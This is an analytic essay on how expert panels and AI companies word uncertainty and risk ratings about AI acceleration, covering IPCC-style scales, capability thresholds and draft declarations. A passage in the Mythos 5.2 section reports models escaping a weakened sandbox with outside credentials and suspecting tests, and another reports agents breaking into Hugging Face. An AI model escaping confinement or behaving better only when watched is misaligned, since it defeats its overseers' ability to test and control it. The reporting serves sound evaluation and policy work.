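The two groups had reasons to avoid a formal scale. The evidence on AI is new, and much of it comes from tests that may not reflect real work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a warning about expert judgement. If people can misjudge the direction of an effect on their own work, a panel's estimate that some outcome has a 70% chance may deserve little trust, and a precise term would make that estimate seem better supported than it is.

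This objection does not apply to the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement, because they involve no probability. Immature evidence is therefore a good reason to omit likelihood terms, but not to omit defined terms altogether. Using "limited evidence" throughout conveys immaturity more consistently than writing "thin" in one paragraph and "still emerging" in another.

Time was a more serious constraint, especially for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone take almost as long. Forty people from different disciplines would have had to learn a scale and apply it to dozens of findings, and even experts working on IPCC reports often misread the IPCC's terms. If the panel had defined "very likely" strictly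 but used it loosely in its hurry, it could have misled readers more than if it had left the term undefined.

Even on a short deadline, a panel could copy an existing scale into its report, which takes a few minutes. Grading the findings takes longer, but the panel could grade only the five or ten that governments are most likely to act on. It could also use the same wording for a claim each time it appears, which takes less time than even this limited grading.

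The hardest problem for a shared scale is deep disagreement. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. If half a panel thinks an outcome nearly certain and the other half thinks it nearly impossible, "experts disagree" is more accurate than "about as likely as not", which describes nobody's opinion and hides the most useful information, which is that the panel is divided.

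It would be more informative to state how far apart the estimates are, as the UN panel does in its section on economics. It gives a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, an intermediate one that output will be 5–7% higher, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. On acceleration, by contrast, the panel writes only that "some forecasters" expect AI's contribution to its own development to speed up progress. It does not repeat the 20% and 8% figures from the *International AI Safety Report*, although it uses that report as a source.

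Ordinary sentences can also express things that a scale cannot. Both groups discuss RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. AI agents outperformed people at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on automated research "mixed" and point out that the test leaves out many real-world difficulties. The UN panel adds that models have improved since those results, so they are "a floor, not a ceiling" for performance. This tells readers that the results probably understate what current models can do, which "medium confidence" would not. But a panel could keep such sentences and add a grade.

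Lack of time will be a weaker reason for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to omit a calibrated vocabulary from its next annual report, which is to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The panel has announced further consultations and more briefs on particular subjects, but not a common scale for expressing certainty.

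## Risk ratings issued by AI companies and their evaluators

An AI company's finding about its own model can oblige the company to act, unlike an IPCC finding, because the company has promised to take certain measures once a model reaches a given level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Some levels concern AI that does AI research, and a company that announced its model had reached one would come close to declaring AI acceleration.

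### Capability levels and risk ratings

| Company | Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" | Progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| OpenAI | High | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
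| OpenAI | Critical | Either an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI progress well above historical rates because of AI's help |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

The definitions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind date from 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, and the new version covers AI research in the same section as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

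All five levels are categorical, and their definitions contain vague words but no probabilities. Anthropic's doubling need only be "plausibly" due to AI, and OpenAI's "several months" could mean three or nine.

Anthropic also rates risk, using words such as "very low" and "low" for the harm it still expects after taking precautions. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do, so the two ratings differ much as a risk differs from a hazard at IARC. Ratings of "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra and "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is far more dangerous.

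### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the word "low"

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Later that summer, Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos 5.1 "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

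IPCC authors in that position could have lowered their confidence without changing the likelihood. Anthropic used one word for both, so readers can't tell from "low" whether the company thought harm more probable or was less sure of its estimate. The two are connected, since weaker evidence makes bad outcomes harder to exclude, but they call for different responses. More research can reduce uncertainty without making the model safer. Anthropic gave no percentage for either "low" or "very low" in that announcement.

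The fullest published argument behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August and covered earlier models. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it "somewhat unlikely".
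- The particular training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Tests of the models' alignment make it "unlikely".

The conclusion is stronger than any single line of evidence behind it, which can be valid. Suppose, with invented figures, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would lower a person's estimate from 50% to the figure for its rating. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the estimate to about 1%. If they share a weakness, it might stay near 20%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be such a weakness.

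Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic had put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere, so the 3.1% could understate how often Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox in real use.

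In June, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos 5 "very low", and in November it called the risk from a much better-behaved successor "low". Anthropic had become more cautious by then, but a reader comparing only the two ratings would think the models had become more dangerous.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but calls Anthropic's marginal risk decisions "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then judges whether the higher numbers cross a threshold. He says most of the resulting decisions are good.

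Anthropic issues its ratings in the company's name. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the word "Critical"

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the company had crossed its own Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that reaching Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

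On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model. By 3 September it had gone further, stating in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold". OpenAI could make the August statement simply because the evidence of safety was too weak, but the September statement required evidence that the model had the ability.

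A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

| Test | Result for Astra | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a widely used browser, supervised by OpenAI's experts | Success after 29 hours, then on the official release after 12 more | The first version lacked some protections |
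| Attack on the core of an operating system, supervised the same way | Success within 12 hours | A single target |
| ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws | 100% | Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |

Irregular's result seems to conflict with the first two rows, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. OpenAI also treats all such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether the word applied, and it chose the more serious class.

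OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for a wider audience, expresses more certainty by dropping "we believe" and stating that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". But its explanation of the finding makes a slightly weaker claim than the definition does: "hardened" becomes "well-protected", "without human intervention" becomes "without a person guiding each step", and the phrase about all severity levels is omitted.

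In December the UK AI Security Institute supplied evidence that bears mainly on the second condition. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had taken over a simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened, and the institute had planted no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models. However, nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

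OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership then judged that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The outside testers contributed evidence but did not approve the rating.

### The latest rulings on automated research

OpenAI's September system card also rates Astra on self-improvement, concluding that it "does not reach our High threshold". In one of five sets of tests, Astra had to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%, below the mark OpenAI uses as an indication of High. In another, Astra sped up the training of a small language model more than its predecessor did, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not demonstrate an ability to run training at full scale.

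These tests measure how well a model does particular tasks, but the definition of High concerns how much it helps researchers overall. A model could fail a fifth of the debugging tasks and still save a laboratory a great deal of time.

OpenAI treated incomplete evidence differently in biology. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI decided that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". The summary of the same chapter omits this qualification and uses "reaches" for both the High rating in biology, which was a precaution, and the Critical rating in cybersecurity, which reflected a demonstrated ability.

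Anthropic made its most recent ruling on 9 November, deciding that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz accepts the misalignment rating but rejects this decision, citing METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, published four days earlier.

Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold gives neither a probability nor a date, so it would be defensible whether the company crossed the threshold a week or a year later. The wording also fits poorly with the threshold, which counts progress that Anthropic *expects* as well as progress it has observed, because a company that thinks it may be about to reach a doubling is close to expecting one.

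The evidence supports more than one answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and fall to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, which comfortably meets the "plausibly" part of the test. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the speed-up reaches a factor of two, and how sure Anthropic must be before it says the test is met. According to Brinsa's account of the private August report, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low.

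In a summary included in the system card for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. Full automation is a much higher bar than a doubling of the pace, so this judgment does not necessarily support Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic's separate rating of the risk from automated research was "low" in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) interprets this rating as less confident than before, because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The risk rating and the threshold decision can both be right, since research may speed up considerably before a catastrophe becomes probable.

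### Evaluators with access to the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

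In mid-November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The comparison with banks overstates these evaluators' authority. A bank examiner usually works for a regulator with legal powers, while these evaluators have access because a company agreed to give it.

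According to Lorica, METR spent 11 weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staffing data, computing use and the performance of unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

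A company's editorial control can differ between two texts by the same evaluator. In METR's study published on 5 November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information. For the summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card four days later, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR disclosed both arrangements, but a reader who sees only a quotation attributed to METR won't know which one applied.

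Publication delays matter more when an assessment concerns the pace of progress. METR's observations in the system card date from 23 September but appeared almost seven weeks later, when the model was released. If the pace has doubled, about as much progress occurred in that interval as used to occur in three months. This is one reason METR directs readers to its later study.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also found that the survey was too small to establish much about the risk. METR still agreed with the rating because other evidence had appeared since, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

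### Arguments over self-rating

The companies' best argument for rating their own models is that they see them first. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, before outsiders normally know that a model exists. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach that level, it encrypted the model's files and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. It published its August warning the day after reaching its conclusion, faster than an IPCC plenary could have.

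AI companies also have some reason to withhold evidence. OpenAI left details out of its public account of Astra's safeguards because attackers could use them, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's study to avoid helping rival developers. OpenAI's rating of Astra is also evidence that a company will sometimes rate itself harshly, since OpenAI could have cited Irregular's failed attacks on fully hardened targets as grounds to stay at High. But a top capability rating, unlike a high risk rating, may also advertise the product.

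Critics reply that self-rating fails for the risks that matter most. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, argues that the Critical level for self-improvement would take effect too late, after seven months at five times the old pace, or almost three years of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" precisely enough to measure one, and that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator. In the Astra system card, SecureBio tested biology and Irregular tested cyberattacks, but again only OpenAI tested self-improvement.

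As a remedy, the essay proposes a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. A company would find this harder to interpret in its own favour, but the proposal depends on a test that works for tasks that long, and METR already finds the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure.

Google DeepMind faces a similar criticism. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the April revision an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin and still reliant on internal judgement.

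A company that rates the risk that remains after safeguards also has to know whether the safeguards work. In August Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its automated filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although the models had not changed. An outside auditor could have missed the gap too, but would have had less reason to assume the filter was working.

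Finally, the companies write the thresholds as well as the ratings. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It revised the threshold for automated research, among other things, between its February and August risk reports. New evidence or changes in the technology can justify such revisions. But the IPCC has kept one likelihood scale since 2010, so readers can compare "very likely" across two reports, while readers of Anthropic's ratings first have to check whether the threshold has changed.

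## Probabilities or a yes-or-no finding for AI acceleration

A panel that is asked whether AI progress is accelerating could place it in a named class, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, or give a probability, as the IPCC does where its evidence allows. Philosophers of science have argued about this choice since the 1950s.

### Whether experts should accept or only estimate

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would need much better evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

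A panel that announces "AI progress is accelerating" has accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. One member may fear that a false alarm would stop useful research, and another that silence would leave governments unprepared. The first will ask for more evidence than the second, even if they have read the same studies and agree on every number. On Rudner's view, the panel can't avoid weighing these harms, so it should discuss openly which mistake would be worse.

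Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and the harm a mistake does depends on the purpose. How sure a doctor must be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus depends on whether it is for children or for animals. A scientist who "accepts" that the batch is safe has to guess how people will use it.

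This argument is strong for AI because a finding of acceleration would reach finance ministries, armies, schools and insurers, whose stakes have little in common. The argument also has a democratic side, which Gregor Betz stressed in 2013. Experts are not elected, so they have no mandate to decide how much risk a country should run.

Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that "the probability is 40%" is also a claim, which a scientist has to accept before reporting it. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a hypothesis about what it is. That seems right for one scientist, but each member of a 40-person panel has their own degree of belief, and the panel must still choose what to print.

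Betz proposed hedging a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. A panel unsure whether the pace of progress will double could write that the evidence does not rule out a doubling. Such a statement is very unlikely to be wrong, so the panel has little need to make value judgements about error. But it may also be of little use to governments, which was the problem with "plausible" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

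Katie Steele argued in 2012 that value judgements return when scientists translate their beliefs into an official scale, such as the IPCC's. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an outcome between 60% and 70%. "Likely" may overstate her belief because it starts at 66%, while "more likely than not" probably understates it because it covers anything above 50%. She has to choose which way to err, and the sensible choice depends on how readers will use the term.

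Reporting a range such as "60–70%" removes most of Steele's problem. Experts must still judge how wide to make the range, but that judgement is much smaller than the one behind a yes-or-no finding. Jeffrey's side therefore has the stronger argument about values, provided the experts have a probability to report, which under the IPCC's rules they often don't.

In 2024 a writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's probability terms, especially in position papers and public statements. The IPCC has used these terms for decades on a bitterly disputed subject, and a vocabulary shared between fields is easier to learn. A suggestion posted with the proposal was to print the probability range after each term instead of defining the terms in a table. The experiments on readers also support this.

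The main objection, which the writer raised in the proposal, is that AI safety researchers sometimes discuss probabilities more extreme than the scale can express. "Virtually certain" covers 99% to 100%, so it cannot separate 99% from 99.99%. "Exceptionally unlikely" likewise covers both one chance in 200 and one in a million. The writer answered that numbers matter most in these cases and that authors should use them instead of words.

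### One event that everybody sees

The best argument for a categorical finding is about coordination and has little to do with how scientists form beliefs. Some responses to AI acceleration work only if several governments or companies make them together, because a developer or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Each needs to know that the others have seen the same signal, and that the others know everyone has seen it.

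If a report publishes a probability of 40%, one government may consider that high enough to act on and another may not, and neither can tell what the other has decided. A declaration gives them all the same yes-or-no finding on the same date. The WHO's second mpox emergency declaration mobilised money in this way, though too late for many people.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects this kind of cooperation in an experiment published in 2012. They had 400 students play a game modelled on climate change in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group, the first ten costing 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. Each player also had a €20 fund and would lose €15 of it if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips.

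An equal share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6 and saved €15. Players could propose a target and pledge a contribution before deciding, but the pledges were not binding. There were four versions of the game:

- Players knew both the threshold and the loss.
- They knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.
- They knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.
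- They knew neither exactly.

Most groups reached the threshold when players knew what it was, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a player loses €15 by holding back chips the group needs to reach it. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip pays. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

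A second experiment, published in 2014, narrowed the range of possible thresholds step by step. Cooperation stayed poor until the range was small enough for the incentive to coordinate to prevail, and then it recovered.

These results support having a known threshold more than they support issuing a declaration. In the experiments, no expert announced anything, and the loss really did begin at the threshold. A panel could define "acceleration" as twice the old pace, but its choice would not make danger begin there. A government that understands this has the same reason as before to leave the cost to others.

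The governments themselves could change the incentives by agreeing on consequences for crossing the line, for example that all of them start inspections. That would make the line certain even if the danger remained uncertain. The experiments also suggest that a panel can be frank about how little it knows about the damage, since uncertainty about damage did not stop groups from cooperating.

### Working out when to act

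Suppose preparing for some AI disaster costs a government 1 unit of money and prevents a loss of 20 units. If the probability of the loss is *p*, doing nothing costs 20 × *p* on average. Acting is worthwhile when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, so the action threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Now suppose the panel calls the loss "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means 0–33%. At 2%, the expected loss is 0.4 and the government should wait. At 30%, it is 6 and the government should act. Both probabilities count as "unlikely", so the government can't tell from the word alone whether to act.

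A second government faces the same loss of 20, but the same precautions would cost it 8 because much of its economy depends on AI companies. Its threshold is 8/20, or 40%. This government can decide from the word "unlikely" alone, since every probability the word covers is below 40%.

| What the panel reports | First government (acts above 5%) | Second government (acts above 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | Wait | Wait |
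| Very unlikely (0–10%) | Unsettled | Wait |
| Unlikely (0–33%) | Unsettled | Wait |
| About as likely as not (33–66%) | Act | Unsettled |
| Likely (66–100%) | Act | Act |

A single yes-or-no finding does worse, because the panel has to set one threshold for both governments. If it declares a danger only above 66%, it will say nothing when the probability is 30%. If the first government takes that silence for safety, it bears an expected loss of 6 that it could have avoided for 1. If the panel lowers the threshold to 5% to suit the first government, it will declare a danger at 10%, and the second government will spend 8 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

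The threshold also depends on how well the precautions work. If they prevent the loss only half the time, the first government's threshold doubles to 10%. If a loss would be 10,000 times as large as the cost of preventing it, the threshold is 0.01%. Even "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) then leaves the government unsure what to do, the worry raised on the Alignment Forum.

These thresholds apply to the probability of a loss, but a panel on AI acceleration would estimate the probability of acceleration. If acceleration has a 40% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of leading to the loss if it does, the probability of the loss through this route is 4%. The first government, which acts above 5%, should still wait. A reader who compared the 40% directly with the 5% threshold would wrongly conclude that it should act, so a panel that publishes only the probability of acceleration should say that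 readers also need the probability that acceleration would lead to the loss.

The same arithmetic shows what a public declaration adds. Suppose the precautions work only if other governments take them too. At a 30% chance of loss, the first government should act if it thinks the others have more than about a 17% chance of joining, because 0.3 × 0.17 × 20 is about 1. At a 10% chance of loss, it needs to think they have at least a 50% chance of joining. The second government, at a 60% chance of loss, needs to think the others have about a 67% chance of joining.

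A probability from the panel helps each government estimate the danger more accurately, and a declaration can help it predict what other governments will do. Governments need both estimates, which is the main reason to look for wording that helps with both.

### What the measurements support

The available data mostly bear on whether progress is getting faster, and less on whether AI is the cause or whether the acceleration continues.

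The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score over time, using models released up to December 2025. The slope rose in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85%. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

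Capabilities on this index started to rise faster, though exactly when is less certain. The index does not show the cause, but the timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models. It also can't show whether progress sped up in subjects it hardly covers. Epoch AI noted in its April 2026 report that the measures that had accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers.

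The index shows no sign that the pace is still increasing. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models two years earlier. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI gave it 166 points, almost exactly on that line. If the trend continues, a model that sets a new record on 1 January 2027 has a 90% probability of scoring between 166 and 176. A record well above 176 would be the first good evidence from this index of a new acceleration.

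METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

Epoch AI's analysis found a 40% acceleration here too, in October 2024, when the time horizon went from doubling every 6.6 months to doubling about every 4.6 months. At the new rate, it grows about 6-fold in a year instead of 3.5-fold. This supports the first claim for software tasks, but individual measurements are very rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

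The most dramatic figure is the sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity. Cotra and Denain put the fall at 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. This large change supports the first claim for one ability at one company over less than a year, but it does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

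The index did not show the acceleration seen in the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a long output, so one that predicts text much better may gain less from working through a problem at length. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. Until someone settles the matter, a panel that looked only at loss would announce a sharp new acceleration, while one that looked only at the index would announce none since 2024.

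Evidence on the second claim comes mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, one obvious alternative to AI as the cause, did not explain the speed-up there. But the share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI is tentative, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. gw offers an alternative explanation for OpenAI's loss curve that involves no help from AI.

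The study's doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz, so it comes on top of any change in early 2024. nostalgebraist points out that if the whole field had doubled its pace twice, the best overall score would now be rising four times as fast as it once did, and it is not. A panel therefore has to say whether its finding about acceleration applies to the leading company, a particular company or the whole field.

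The third claim has the weakest support. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that does not amount to a forecast that acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the possible feedback loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models.

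Davidson thinks the METR study is strong evidence for the first stage. It is weaker evidence about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments has not slowed research yet but still could. On the third, some recent progress came from new training methods that made improvement easier, which suggests that research effort yields somewhat more progress than he had thought. An earlier version of the piece called a self-sustaining explosion far from inevitable, but he now considers it more likely.

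| Evidence | Are capabilities rising faster? | Is AI the cause? | Will the rise continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Yes, since about 2024, mainly in mathematics and programming | No evidence | No further bend since September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, for software tasks | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Yes, for text prediction, since early 2026 | Disputed | Too early to tell |
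| METR's study of Anthropic | Yes, at one company | Probably, but much of the evidence is secret | No obstacle seen for the next year |

### Three drafts

The following drafts are illustrations with invented probabilities, and no panel has proposed them. They all concern the Epoch index because it covers many companies and anyone can check it.

The first draft follows Jeffrey:

> The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. There is a 40% probability that it will rise by at least 21 points during 2027.

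A gain of 21 points is one and a half times the current pace. On 1 January 2028 anyone could look up the result and calculate the panel's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The panel's 40% forecast would score 0.6², or 0.36, if the index gained 21 points, and 0.4², or 0.16, if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

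This method rewards honesty. If the true chance is 40%, a panel that says so will score 0.24 on average, which is better than the 0.33 averaged by a panel that plays down the danger and says 10%. A single result proves very little, so the panel would need to make perhaps twenty such forecasts, on different measures and dates.

The second draft is a plain category:

> AI progress has accelerated.

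A yes-or-no finding on AI acceleration would be short enough for a headline, and governments could act on it immediately. But it would be almost impossible to score, because whether it is true depends on which things the reader compares.

| Possible meaning | Verdict on the data so far |
|---|---|
| The Epoch index is rising faster than before April 2024 | True |
| The Epoch index is rising faster than it was a year ago | Not shown |
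| OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster than before February 2026 | True |

If a panel defined the category more precisely, someone could count its false alarms and misses, but governments would still judge the count differently. For the first government in the earlier example, a false alarm wastes 1 and a miss costs 19 more than acting would have, so ten false alarms would be worth accepting to avoid one miss. For the second government, a false alarm wastes 8 and a miss costs 12 more than acting, so even two false alarms would be too many. Rudner would expect this, since the same record of successes and failures can be good or bad depending on the costs.

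The third draft is a hybrid, with the definition and the trigger fixed in advance:

> "Accelerated progress" means that the best score on the September 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by at least 21 points in twelve months. We will declare it within a week of that rise. We will issue an early notice whenever we think it has at least a 20% chance of happening in the next twelve months. Our current estimate is 40%, so an early notice is in force. Evidence on whether AI is causing the present pace is limited, and experts disagree.

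This gives governments a public event to coordinate on, and an earlier one for those that need more warning. It also includes the number, so a government whose threshold matches neither level can make its own decision. The last sentence separates the cause from the pace and gives no probability for the cause, as the IPCC's rules would probably require with evidence like this.

People could score the draft in three ways. They could check whether the declaration came when the definition was met, which takes no judgement. They could count how many early notices preceded a real crossing and how many did not. And they could calculate Brier scores for the printed estimates.

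The trigger needs some margin because models are released at irregular intervals. On 16 December 2025 the best score was 18.4 points higher than a year before. The next day the gain was 12.4 points, only because OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, had entered the comparison. A trigger at 18 points would have set off a declaration, even though the long-run slope was still 14 points a year. A trigger at 21 points would not have, and the gain of about 16 points in the year to mid-September 2026 also falls short of it.

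The draft names a version of the index because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 points in one version of the data and 153.1 in a later one. Changes of this size would rarely matter, but a company or government that disliked a declaration could exploit them. However, if the version is fixed, the strongest models will eventually answer nearly everything in the old tests, and the score will then stop rising even if AI keeps improving.

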